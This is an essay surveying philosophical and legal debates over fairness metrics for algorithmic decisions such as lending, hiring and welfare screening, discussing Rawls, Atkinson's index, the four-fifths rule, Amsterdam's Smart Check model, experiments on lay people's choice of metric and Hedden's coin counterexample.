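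To apply this rule, people must decide which of life's biases are unjust. Some parents raise their children's IQ by reading to them at bedtime, and this may be more common in some cultures than in others. A luck egalitarian objects to the resulting inequality because the children did not choose their parents. Other philosophers hold that reading to one's children never creates an injustice. An auditor could not determine who is right even with a complete history of the cultural groups being compared.

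The rule also fails in cases where people agree about the injustice. In one of Hertweck and colleagues' counterexamples, discrimination has left the mothers in one group too poor to move away from chemical factories, and the pollution makes a painful, life-shortening disorder more common among their children. Treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines. A perfect test shows which foetuses need it, so the group near the factories gets the treatment more often. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to treat some healthy foetuses or leave some sick ones untreated. Either choice would harm someone without helping anyone.

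The other counterexample is a flood. Rescue drones save the most lives if they go to the crowded city, where most of one group lives, but then members of that group are ten times as likely to survive as people in the suburbs. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for equal chances of rescue, even if the groups live apart because of a harmless preference and nobody has suffered an injustice. They accept that a city may have to balance this against the number of lives saved. They concede that this example is less robust than the one about the disorder, and a reader who would save as many people as possible will not accept it.

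Fair equality of chances accounts for both verdicts. Need justifies treatment, and everyone with the same need gets the same treatment. Everyone in the flood has an equal claim to rescue, so nothing justifies unequal chances, and statistical parity follows. Past injustice can still matter, because it may be a reason to reject a particular justifier. For example, if discrimination created a borrower's risk of default, someone may deny that the risk justifies refusing the loan, but she must first decide what lenders owe to people whom others have wronged.

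### What Rawls's theory leaves open

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, adopts a single theory, Rawls's theory of justice, and works out what it implies. Rawls holds that everyone should have the same basic liberties. In his view, social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and benefit the least advantaged most. This last condition is the difference principle. Buijsman applies equality of opportunity to decisions about access to positions in society, such as hiring and education, and the difference principle to most other decisions.

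Under the difference principle, a bank should look at how its loans affect the welfare of the worst-off. Buijsman discusses Zou and Khern-am-nuai's study of mortgage applications, in which a fairness-aware model approved 12,494 black applicants, compared with 4,722 under the original model. Although the average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820, total lending to black applicants rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. But the overall false positive rate more than quadrupled, and Buijsman thinks it plausible that the additional defaults would leave black applicants poorer as a group. Because defaults do so much damage, Buijsman recommends concentrating on false positives in lending.

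Whether statistical parity benefits group B depends on a number that Rawls's theory does not contain, which is how much harm a default does relative to the good a repaid loan does. Suppose that a loan benefits a borrower who repays it by 1 unit and harms a borrower who defaults by x units. The lender's 20 loans to group B, of which 16 are repaid, then have a net benefit of 16 − 4x. To match the selection rate in group A, the lender would have to make 50 loans in B, where only 20 people would repay. Even if all 20 were among the borrowers, the net benefit would be 20 − 30x. This exceeds 16 − 4x only if x is less than about 0.15, so if a default does a fifth as much harm as a repaid loan does good, statistical parity makes B worse off.

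Metrics that compare groups also do not measure the absolute welfare of the worst-off, which is what the difference principle is about. A lender that refuses everybody has a false positive rate of zero in every group but helps no one. Buijsman therefore uses the metric only as a starting point and makes the absolute welfare of the worst-off the final test. Buijsman also says that people rarely know how a system will affect that welfare in the long run, and that they have no single measure of welfare that works for loans, diagnoses and all other uses.

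Even people who accept Rawls's theory have to decide which of its principles applies. Buijsman puts a system that diagnoses lung cancer under the difference principle. A missed cancer probably does more harm than a false alarm that doctors will check, so the hospital should try to equalise false negative rates. But Buijsman also derives a form of statistical parity from the other principle, and accepts that health may be so important to people's opportunities that this principle should apply instead. A hospital that follows Rawls could therefore end up with either metric. It would also have to decide whether the worst-off are its sickest patients or, as Buijsman holds, the poorest members of society.

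Heidari and colleagues derived equalized odds from a principle that they also attribute to Rawls. They assumed that outcomes reflect what people are accountable for, whereas Buijsman assumes that talent is equally distributed across groups, so unequal outcomes suggest unequal opportunities. Rawls wrote about how a just society as a whole would work, so Buijsman also has to argue that a single bank should follow the same principles.

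### Individuals, groups and mistakes

Most theories of distributive justice concern what individuals should receive, but fairness metrics compare groups. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) explain this mismatch by arguing that the metrics check whether shortfalls from what a theory requires are worse for some groups than others, not whether the theory is satisfied. Real systems fall short of the theory, but if every individual received exactly what it required, there would be no shortfalls to compare.

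Suppose that justice requires loans for all and only the people who would repay. The lender then wrongly refused 20 people in A and 8 in B. All 28 refusals are unjust under this theory, but it contains no rule for how an imperfect lender should distribute its mistakes. The rate of wrongful refusals is 0.10 in A and 0.04 in B if measured per applicant, but 0.20 in both if measured per person who would repay. A metric therefore requires a second norm, about how mistakes should be distributed. Hertweck and colleagues suspect that most theorists of justice omitted this norm because they considered putting a theory into practice a technical matter.

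In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), Kuppler, Kern and colleagues used philosophical theories of distributive justice to identify limitations of prominent fairness metrics. They argue that metrics based on equality of opportunity apply only when people should get what they deserve, and not when a decision should aim for equality, give everyone enough or give priority to the worst-off.

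In an example from Hertweck and colleagues' paper, ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets four, everyone dies. Suppose the ten people belong to two groups of five, and compare this equal division with one that saves four people in each group. Both divisions pass any test that requires the groups to have equal average shares or survival rates. Someone who believes people should get enough would see a large difference between the two divisions, but comparisons between the groups cannot show it.

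### Atkinson's index

Welfare economists have derived metrics from explicit moral premises for longer than computer scientists have, and more rigorously. In *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970), Anthony Atkinson began with a social welfare function, a rule for judging how good a distribution of incomes is overall. He assumed that social welfare is the average of some function V(y) of each person's income y, and that V rises more and more slowly as income grows. Under these assumptions, moving a pound from a richer person to a poorer one improves welfare as long as it does not reverse their positions.

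The next step is to find the income y* that would produce the same welfare if everybody had it, so that V(y*) equals the average of V(y). If m is the mean income, the inequality index is I = 1 − y*/m. This is the share of total income that society could throw away without loss of welfare, provided it divided the rest equally. Finally, Atkinson required that doubling everyone's income leave the index unchanged. Only one family of functions meets all these conditions: V(y) = y^(1−e)/(1−e), with the logarithm of y taking its place when e = 1. For n people and e other than 1, the index is therefore

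I = 1 − [(1/n) Σ (yᵢ/m)^(1−e)]^(1/(1−e)).

The premises determine everything in the formula except e, which represents how much society dislikes inequality and must be greater than 0. Changing e can change which of two societies counts as more unequal. Each of the societies below has three people and a mean income of 8.

| Incomes | y* at e = 0.5 | Index at e = 0.5 | y* at e = 5 | Index at e = 5 |
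|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 10, 10 | 7.70 | 0.038 | 5.20 | 0.35 |
| 5, 5, 14 | 7.50 | 0.063 | 5.52 | 0.31 |

At e = 0.5, the society with incomes of 5, 5 and 14 is more unequal, because one person has far more than the others. At e = 5, the other society is more unequal, because the poorest person's income dominates the calculation and its poorest person has 4 rather than 5. The ranking reverses when e is about 3.4. Two economists could therefore accept all of Atkinson's premises and use the same incomes, but disagree about which society is more unequal because they chose different values of e.

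People can discuss e because it has a meaning outside the formula. A transfer might take a pound from one person and give it to another with half the income, but lose part of it on the way. At e = 0.5, the transfer is worthwhile if at least 71 pence arrive. At e = 5, about 3 pence are enough. People who find it absurd to lose 97 pence to deliver 3 have a reason to reject e = 5.

Some comparisons do not require a value for e. Incomes of 6, 8 and 10 are less unequal than either distribution in the table for every e above 0, because the poorest person, and the poorest two together, have at least as large a share of the total, and in each comparison one of these shares is larger. But this result depends on Atkinson's other premises, which people can also dispute. For example, some economists assume that inequality stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same amount, not by the same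 percentage, and they arrive at a different family of indices.

### What derivation achieves

All of these derivations still require what the AI Ethics Impact Group calls positing, but in the premises rather than in the choice of metric. The auditor posits that the ability to repay is what justifies a loan and infers the metric from that, instead of positing directly that false positive rates should be equal.

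Deriving a metric from moral premises is progress, because people have more to say about the premises than about the metric. Few loan applicants have an opinion on whether a metric that is 0.20 for one group and 0.05 for another should be equal for both, but many have one on whether a bank may hold the effects of old housing discrimination against them. Derivation also exposes inconsistent positions. Suppose a regulator believes that only the ability to repay justifies a difference in people's chances of a loan, but also demands equal selection rates. If repayment rates differ between groups, a lender can satisfy both requirements only if its decisions are unrelated to who would repay.

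A defender of derivation can reply that applied ethics never offers more than this. A doctor who infers from respect for autonomy that she must tell a patient his diagnosis relies on a view of what autonomy involves, and an economist who recommends a tax relies on a premise like e. Yet hardly anyone would say that they merely posited their conclusions. If a derivation may not use any disputed premise, nobody has ever derived anything in ethics, and the group's claim applies no more to indicators than to other ethical conclusions.

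The reply refutes the view that no argument could show the choice of an indicator to be mistaken. The regulator with the inconsistent demands has made a mistake, and a colleague could prove it to her. But the group can accept the reply and keep its main point. Everyone in the dispute over the lender may agree that it should not refuse people because of the group they belong to, and still disagree about what justifies a refusal.

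People sometimes reason from a metric or a case back to a theory. Loi and colleagues looked for a moral theory that would support sufficiency, and Hertweck and colleagues gave up a plausible rule because they could not accept its consequences for sick children. Philosophers have long adjusted principles and judgements about cases to fit each other, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The method is respectable, but an auditor who uses it cannot present her metric simply as a result of her theory, since she may have chosen the theory partly because she liked the metric.

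Someone also has to choose the premises. Heidari and colleagues take no position on which features people are accountable for and leave that decision to experts and the people with a stake in the system. Roemer proposed that each society decide this democratically.

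## Who should choose the indicators, and how well does deliberation work?

People may have to posit indicators, or the moral premises from which they derive them. Saying that experts, stakeholders or a whole society should do this does not settle what would make their decision a good one. For example, a city council that wanted its lenders to report a fairness metric could pick one at random. Nobody would have acted in bad faith, but a loan applicant who disliked the chosen metric could reasonably complain that the council had no reason for choosing it.

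### What separates a good choice from an arbitrary one

The council could start with reflective equilibrium, testing each metric on cases. Suppose it favours equal false positive rates. The lender in the earlier example could equalise them by making 12 more loans to people in B who would default. Few councillors would call that fairer, so they have a reason to drop the metric, or to keep it only where a false positive benefits the person who gets it. The method corrects careless choices but does not guarantee agreement, because a banker and a housing campaigner who start from different convictions can settle on different equilibria.

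A second standard is that the people affected should take part, because they often know things that the experts do not and have to live with the result. The lender made 14 loans to people who would default and refused 14 people who would have repaid. It will learn about the defaults because they cost it money, but nobody can identify the refused applicants who would have repaid, not even the applicants themselves. They cannot send a delegate to the council's meeting, so somebody has to speak for refused applicants in general.

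Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, criticise audits for relying on machine learning researchers and practitioners, who can miss problems that only appear once a system is in use. They arrange values in a circle, so that neighbours such as privacy and security share a motive and opposites such as privacy and explainability tend to conflict. They then match each kind of participant with a suitable way of presenting the system, because a confusion matrix, for example, means little to most life insurance applicants. They contrast this with the approach of the AI Ethics Impact Group, which they call "deterministic". That word suits the later step, in which an assessor looks up a grade that others have already agreed, better than it suits the group's call for fresh deliberation at every level.

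The council should also publicly give reasons that the losing side can answer. "We chose selection rates because lenders already record them" may be a poor reason, but a critic who hears it can offer to collect better data. The council should also be willing to change the metric if it works badly. But if the metric changes every year, lenders cannot plan around it and nobody can compare one year's figures with the next.

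One objection to all of these standards is that deliberation may reflect only power or ignorance. Suppose the bank sends a lawyer and two statisticians to the meeting, and the applicants send one volunteer. The statisticians explain that predictive parity is the only measure of accuracy they can calculate from the bank's records. Everyone agrees to use it, and the minutes report a consensus. If nobody in the room knows that landlords kept group B out of the northern town, nobody will ask whether that history matters.

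A defender of deliberation can reply that agreement is not the only test of an indicator. It also has to be a sign of the criterion it serves. If everyone at the meeting had chosen the share of applicants who get an answer within three days, they would all have been wrong, because a lender can answer quickly and still discriminate. The indicators also have to be consistent with each other and with the facts. An applicant who was not invited can raise any of these points later, and the council would have to answer her.

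This reply rules out absurd choices but does much less to constrain the bank's statisticians. Predictive parity is relevant to fair lending, consistent and easy to calculate, so it passes all these tests, but so do several metrics that would have suited the applicants better. Whoever controls the meeting can still choose among the metrics that pass. Participation therefore matters most when arguments can't settle which metric to use.

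### The four-fifths rule

The best-known indicator in American discrimination law began as a compromise. In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a committee of specialists in employment testing, and the state published the committee's guidelines the next year. Some members reportedly wanted to treat an employer as suspect when one group's selection rate fell below 70 per cent of another's, others wanted the threshold at 90 per cent, and they settled on 80 per cent.

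Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". They may also act on a smaller difference if it is statistically and practically significant, or disregard a larger difference based on very few people.

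The Guidelines concern hiring and promotion, but the same calculation applies to the lender, whose ratio of 0.4 is half of what the rule requires. The lender could reach 0.8 by approving 40 people in B instead of 20. Only 20 people in B would repay, so at least half of those loans would default. Or it could reach 0.8 by approving 25 people in A instead of 50, which would turn away at least 15 who would have repaid, without approving anyone else in B.

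The ratio also depends on whether people count acceptances or rejections. An employer who accepts 98 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another passes the four-fifths test, with a ratio of 0.82. But the same employer rejects 2 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, so applying the test to rejections would show a tenfold difference.

The ratio belongs to the first step of a longer legal argument, so a ratio of 0.4 starts that argument but doesn't decide it. The Guidelines never offered the ratio as a definition of fairness, in which these would be weaknesses. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for jobs to which neither was significantly related. Under the law as Congress amended it in 1991, a worker has to show that a particular practice causes a disparate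 impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Developers of hiring software adopted the four-fifths ratio without most of the reasoning behind it. Pymetrics, a start-up that screened job applicants with computer games, checked its models against the ratio before releasing them. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and employers who use the tools must publish the ratios, although the city sets no pass mark. In the 2022 paper *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen argue that computer scientists turned a rule of thumb for investigators into a formula for fairness and lost the legal reasoning that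 gave it a purpose. The criticism is persuasive about software that developers tune until the ratio reaches 0.8. The original committee had reasons to treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, but those reasons do not show that a system just above that threshold is fair.

The rule's legal position is now precarious. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That December the Justice Department removed such liability from its regulations for recipients of federal money. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, dated June 9, 2026, that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The federal personnel office deleted references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform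 Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, though federal agencies must still select people by job-related methods.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against private employers, plans to go further. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw its interpretive parts of the Guidelines from January 2027, without binding the other agencies that adopted them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The commission does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December. But the June opinion does not have the force of law, and workers can still sue, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out.

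The dispute is mainly about what the ratio indicates. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, whatever the employer intended. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that a disparity matters only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination. It would still admit statistics as one factor among several, but would presume that requirements such as aptitude tests are job related. Both sides could accept the same ratio of 0.4, but the Guidelines would require the employer to justify the procedure, while the Office would treat the ratio as evidence of the employer's motives, which other evidence might outweigh.

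The lawyers also argue that the indicator changes the behaviour it measures. Their main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others in a promotion exam. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and the Supreme Court ruled that doing so was racial discrimination. Former leaders of the agencies that enforce these laws reply that the lawyers' opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports their view that the majority in the New Haven case had already explained how to reconcile liability for disparate impact with liability for disparate treatment.

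By the standards above, the four-fifths rule has a mixed record. The people who wrote it could explain why there should be a simple threshold, since investigators with limited time need to know where to look. They had no comparable reason for choosing 80 percent over 75. That is tolerable when the threshold only flags cases for investigation, because later steps can correct part of the damage from wasted or missed investigations. It is much harder to defend when the threshold is the whole test. The rule did badly on revision, since the number stayed the same for almost half a century and the people now trying to remove it are not proposing a better one.

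### A specification written mostly by industry

Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) turned the AI Ethics Impact Group's model into VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a document that companies can apply to their products. They repeat the group's statement that each level requires new deliberation. The preface lists the people who took part in the deliberation.

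One person from the manufacturer Bosch and one from the Digital Trust Forum initiated the project, and VDE staff led it and wrote the text. Of the 17 other experts in the project group, nine came from large companies: four from the chemicals firm BASF, three from Siemens and two from the software firm SAP. Four came from universities, including Hubig, and the rest from a technology transfer institute, a think tank and a testing company. None is listed as coming from a trade union or a consumer association. According to the preface, a consortium of this kind does not need all potential stakeholders to take part, and VDE published no draft for outsiders to comment on.

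The companies had an evident interest in the result. Hauschke and Hildebrandt hope that the specification will help firms show that they comply with European law and differentiate their products in the market, so some of the companies may be graded by indicators that their own staff helped to choose. They were also well placed to know which records a developer can realistically keep, and a rule written without them might have required documents that nobody could produce. Their interest does not show that any particular indicator is bad, and the constraints on adequate specification apply to BASF's experts as to everybody else. But it does mean that a rejected applicant has no reason to defer to the specification where several indicators would have been defensible.

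An indicator can be revised without changing the value or the criterion behind it. After two years of further work, Hauschke and Hildebrandt kept the AI Ethics Impact Group's question about whether the data's origin is documented, but changed the answers. Logging and version control are no longer enough for the top grade, which now requires structured datasheets. These are standard forms that describe a data set, including who collected the data, how they collected it and how they handled it. A lender that bought its repayment records from a broker could have logged every file it received and still miss the top grade if the broker never said how it had collected them. The new grades are arguably closer to the criterion, which was disclosure of the data's origin.

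The specification also sets no minimum grades, leaving companies, users or public authorities to set their own. This division of labour is sensible up to a point. A hospital can demand a higher grade for transparency than a games company does, but it cannot easily demand an answer to a question that the experts left out.

### Choosing a metric for small loans

Experts can also try to settle on an indicator for one narrow use. Small personal loans, for a car or a wedding, are a good candidate because banks consider little more than income and employment before granting them. A natural proposal is conditional demographic parity, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell developed with European discrimination law in mind. Their version of demographic parity compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people approved. Conditional demographic parity makes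 the same comparison among applicants who are alike in some other respect.

In the lending example, people in B make up 80 of the 130 applicants refused, or 62 per cent, but only 20 of the 70 approved, or 29 per cent. When the auditor looks at each town separately, the disparity disappears, as it did for approval rates.

| Applicants compared | B's share of those refused | B's share of those approved |
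|---|---|---|
| All | 80/130 = 62% | 20/70 = 29% |
| North only | 8/40 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |
| South only | 72/90 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |

Whether the lender appears fair therefore depends on which factors are allowed to explain a disparity. Many people would reject postcode, since it often stands in for ethnicity, but accept income and employment, since they bear on whether someone can repay. But suppose that every northern applicant earns more than 30,000 euros a year and no southern applicant does. Dividing applicants at that income then gives the same table as dividing them by town, so a committee that excluded postcodes on principle but accepted income would still be letting the lender explain the disparity by where applicants live.

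The parties also have predictable preferences. A bank gains from every condition the committee accepts, because each can explain away some of the disparity, and with enough conditions there are too few applicants in each category to compare. Refused applicants gain from having fewer conditions. The parties' preferences also differ on error rates, since the bank loses money on people who default and applicants lose out when the bank refuses people who would have repaid. Credit experts can tell the committee how well income predicts repayment, but they have no special authority on whether women who earn less because of unequal pay should bear the consequences when they apply for a loan.

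### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to involve the people affected by its Smart Check model, which was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved further investigation. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in June 2025 that the city took outside advice, avoided inputs such as nationality and gender, and tested for bias, paying particular attention to people the model wrongly flagged. The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates.

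The first version of the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed the difference in their tests. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also performed no better than caseworkers. The city ended the project that November.

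The Participation Council had objected to the project itself as well as to how the developers measured bias. Deliberation about indicators can easily miss this kind of objection, because asking a welfare recipient which error rate should be equal assumes that there will be a model. The city went ahead anyway, so its consultation was weaker than it looked. But it was willing to revise, and it did more with its metrics than most organisations do. It had said what would count as failure, measured it on live cases and stopped when the model failed.

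### What people choose when researchers ask them

If ordinary people mostly preferred the same metric, a council could adopt it with some confidence. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) summarise three of the experiments that have looked for such a preference. Srivastava and colleagues (2019) showed people predictions of criminal risk and cancer risk, and found that most choices fitted simple metrics such as statistical parity. Harrison and colleagues (2020) asked 502 online workers to compare models for deciding on bail. A slim majority preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but a substantial minority preferred equal accuracy. In a hiring experiment by Sengewald and colleagues, participants thought systems were fairer if they satisfied equality of opportunity or equalized odds than if they satisfied statistical parity.

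The results vary with the setting, as one would expect if people care about how mistakes affect those involved. They also vary with the method. Some researchers show people the trade-off between two metrics and ask them to choose, while others infer a metric from the predictions people prefer. This makes it hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the setting, such as bail or cancer, and how much comes from the method.

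Kandul and colleagues wanted to know whether ethical guidance would change people's choices. In March 2024 they recruited 109 students of science and technology at the University of Zurich, with an average age of 23. The students imagined an employment agency that uses predictions to allocate places in a coaching programme to black and white job seekers. A place costs $10,000, nobody finds work without one, and some people do not find work even with one. The students had to choose one of four quantities to compare between the groups:

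- accuracy, the share of people about whom the prediction was right
- the selection rate, as in statistical parity
- the true positive rate, as in equality of opportunity
- the share of all job seekers in the group who got a place and then found work, which the researchers call the true positives comparison.

Half of the students chose a metric directly. The other half answered two questions that together determined the metric. They first decided who counts as benefiting: everyone who gets coaching, only those who get coaching and find work, or everyone for whom the prediction is correct. They then decided whether fairness requires equal average benefits for all job seekers or only for those who would find work if coached.

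| Metric | Chosen without guidance (54 students) | Chosen with guidance (55 students) | Expected if guided students answered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 | about 9 |
| Selection rate | 14 | 8 | about 9 |
| True positive rate | 17 | 31 | about 28 |
| True positives comparison | 4 | 10 | about 9 |

Guidance clearly changed the students' choices, which Kandul and colleagues take as evidence that an ethical framework helps lay people make more informed decisions. But the last column suggests that the guided students may have answered at random. Three of the six possible combinations of answers led to the true positive rate, because any account of who benefits gives that metric once the comparison covers only people who would find work. Students who answered at random would therefore have chosen it half the time. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the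 guided choices from random ones, though students with strong and evenly divided opinions would have produced the same pattern.

They put most weight on the true positives comparison, which they think best reflects the benefits to job seekers. They report a z-score of 3.28 for its rise in popularity, which would be strong evidence that the rise was not due to chance. But an increase from 4 of 54 students to 10 of 55 gives a z-score of only about 1.7, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. The evidence for an overall change in students' choices is much stronger than the evidence for this shift.

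(One of the published rates also looks wrong. Of every 100 white job seekers, 88 got a place and 69 of those found work, so 19 had coaching without success. If those 69 were 78 per cent of everyone who could have found work, as the paper has it, only about 12 people could not have. The figure of 78 per cent is what one gets by dividing 69 by 88, which is the positive predictive value. The corrected true positive rates are about 95 per cent for white and 87 per cent for black job seekers, so the gap hardly changes.)

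The guided students did not agree on the moral question either. Thirty-one of the 55 thought the comparison should be limited to people who would find work, and 24 thought all job seekers deserved the same average benefit. The instructions offered cost-effectiveness as a reason for the first view, and about half of the students found it persuasive. After an hour in the laboratory, they still disagreed about what justifies unequal outcomes, which the moral theories also left open.

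Students also overestimated how many others agreed with them. About 65 per cent of those without guidance predicted that their own metric would be the most popular, although no metric attracted more than 35 per cent. Council members who never discuss their preferences could easily make the same mistake, which is a reason to have them deliberate together. None of these experiments included deliberation. They recorded private choices, so they provide evidence about the opinions people would bring to a discussion, but little evidence about what they would conclude.

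The choice of metric then affected how fair the decisions seemed. The students calculated the gap for their chosen metric, then rated the fairness of the agency's decisions, which were the same for everyone. Those who chose accuracy, where the gap was 5 percentage points, gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7. Those who chose the true positives comparison, where the gap was 23 points, gave 2.5. Kandul and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap mattered and the metric did not. Their design cannot clearly separate the two, since each metric had only one gap. Students who were already less troubled by the decisions may also have been drawn to accuracy. Still, the researchers are right to warn that whoever designs the guidance can steer people towards a metric and so influence whether they judge the decisions to be fair.

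The students agreed more about the case than about the metrics. Before anyone had mentioned a metric, they rated the decisions as fairer to white job seekers than to black ones, by 4.5 to 3.5 on average. They could see from a table of correct and incorrect predictions who was worse off, but they disagreed about which metric expressed that disadvantage. A council might therefore do better to begin with cases, as reflective equilibrium recommends, and then ask which metrics would have identified the cases that troubled people.

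Some recent workshops proceed in roughly this way. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues developed a method for an app that helps people with chronic lung disease notice when their condition is getting worse. The app combines a questionnaire with measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature, and advises patients to rest, take more medicine or call a doctor. Its designers have to decide how high the risk must be before it recommends a call. A lower threshold protects patients better but sends more of them to the doctor.

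Ziegfeld and colleagues first spoke to a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, and turned their dilemmas into three short illustrated stories. In a two-hour workshop, participants discussed the values at stake in each story. Stories are a good way to involve people who would have nothing to say about false positive rates, but they also give the organisers a good deal of influence. Ziegfeld and colleagues chose responsibility as the theme, decided in advance how the app would behave, and gave participants a list of common healthcare values to help them express themselves.

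The pilot's three participants came from the researchers' own institute because they were available. They could show whether the instructions made sense and whether two hours were enough. But they had no personal stake as patients or doctors, so the pilot could not show whether a patient afraid of suffocating and a doctor with a full waiting room would agree on a threshold.

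## Is any fairness metric a necessary condition of fairness?

A council that has chosen a metric still has to decide what to conclude about a lender that fails it. If equal false positive rates are necessary for fairness, the lender in the earlier example is unfair, however it reached its decisions. If they are not necessary, the lender may be able to show that it was fair by explaining how it reached those decisions.

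A single system that is clearly fair but fails a metric would show that the metric is not a necessary condition of fairness, however many unfair systems also fail it. Such counterexamples are hard to establish because people rarely agree that a real system is fair. If a bank seems fair despite unequal false positive rates, someone who considers equal rates necessary can reply that the unequal rates show the bank is unfair after all.

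### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden avoids this difficulty with an imaginary case in which it is hard to find any unfairness. Each person in a population is randomly given a weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. Hedden's predictor uses the number on each person's label as their risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. It doesn't use the room assignments, and any other method would do worse on average.

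In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels.

| Quantity ("positive" means heads) | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives, false positives | 9, 3 | 6, 4 |
| False negatives, true negatives | 1, 7 | 4, 6 |
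| Base rate | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 0.30 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 0.10 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Negative predictive value | 7/8 = 0.875 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
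| Overall error rate | 4/20 = 0.20 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Selection rate | 12/20 = 0.60 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Predicted positives divided by actual positives | 12/10 = 1.2 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

Each row below the base rate corresponds to a metric that requires the two rooms to be equal, and the predictor fails all ten. The only one of Hedden's eleven metrics that it passes is calibration within groups. Of the people with a score of 0.75, 9 in 12 get heads, of those with 0.125, 1 in 8 do, and the scores in room B are just as accurate. (No score occurs in both rooms, so there is nothing to compare between them. Calibration holds because each score matches its own frequency.)

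In this example, a fair predictor fails ten of the eleven metrics even though the two rooms have equal base rates. It fails them because most coins in room A have a strong bias, while those in room B are close to even, and any predictor makes more mistakes about coins that are close to even. Researchers usually attribute conflicts between metrics to unequal base rates, which can't be the cause here.

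Error rates also depend on who else is in the room. Suppose ten more people enter room B with coins that always land tails, and the predictor is right about all of them. The false positive rate in room B falls from 4/10 to 4/20, from above room A's rate to below it, even though nothing has changed for the four people the predictor was wrong about.

The philosopher Robert Long has argued against requiring equal false positive rates. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, quote the verdict that this equality "does not track anything about fairness". According to Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Long's concern is that a decision maker should be able to judge from a score how confident to be about a person. If scores are a worse guide to this for one group than for the other, the effect is the same as holding the groups to different thresholds.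 In the coin case, equalising the false positive rates by lowering room B's to 0.30 would require the predictor to predict tails for about a quarter of the people with coins labelled 0.6, although their coins favour heads, and heads for the rest.

Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group, meaning that their membership causes or explains how the predictor treats them. An interviewer who marks a candidate down for poor eye contact may be unfair to her without being unfair in this way. Hedden also accepts that failing a metric can be evidence of unfairness.

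In another respect, the conclusion is stronger than a denial that equal error rates are necessary for fairness. If the coin predictor is perfectly fair, as Hedden believes, a gap in error rates is not even a pro tanto unfairness that something else outweighs. So someone who gives up the claim that equal rates are necessary can't simply fall back on the claim that unequal rates always count against a system.

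### Predictions and decisions

A critic may object that the predictions in the two rooms have no consequences for anyone and so cannot be unfair. Hedden replies that the critic has then conceded that the predictor is fair. If unfairness arises only when someone acts on the predictions, it is more natural to blame the action. Hedden adds that beliefs alone can wrong people. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at his club, where a woman took him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Her assumption would have been objectionable even if she had said nothing.

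Hedden's last reply adds consequences to the case. Suppose everyone predicted to get heads pays a fine, but only people who actually get heads deserve one. Of the people who get tails, three of the ten in room A and four of the ten in room B pay the fine anyway. Hedden maintains that this is bad luck and that nobody has paid because of their room.

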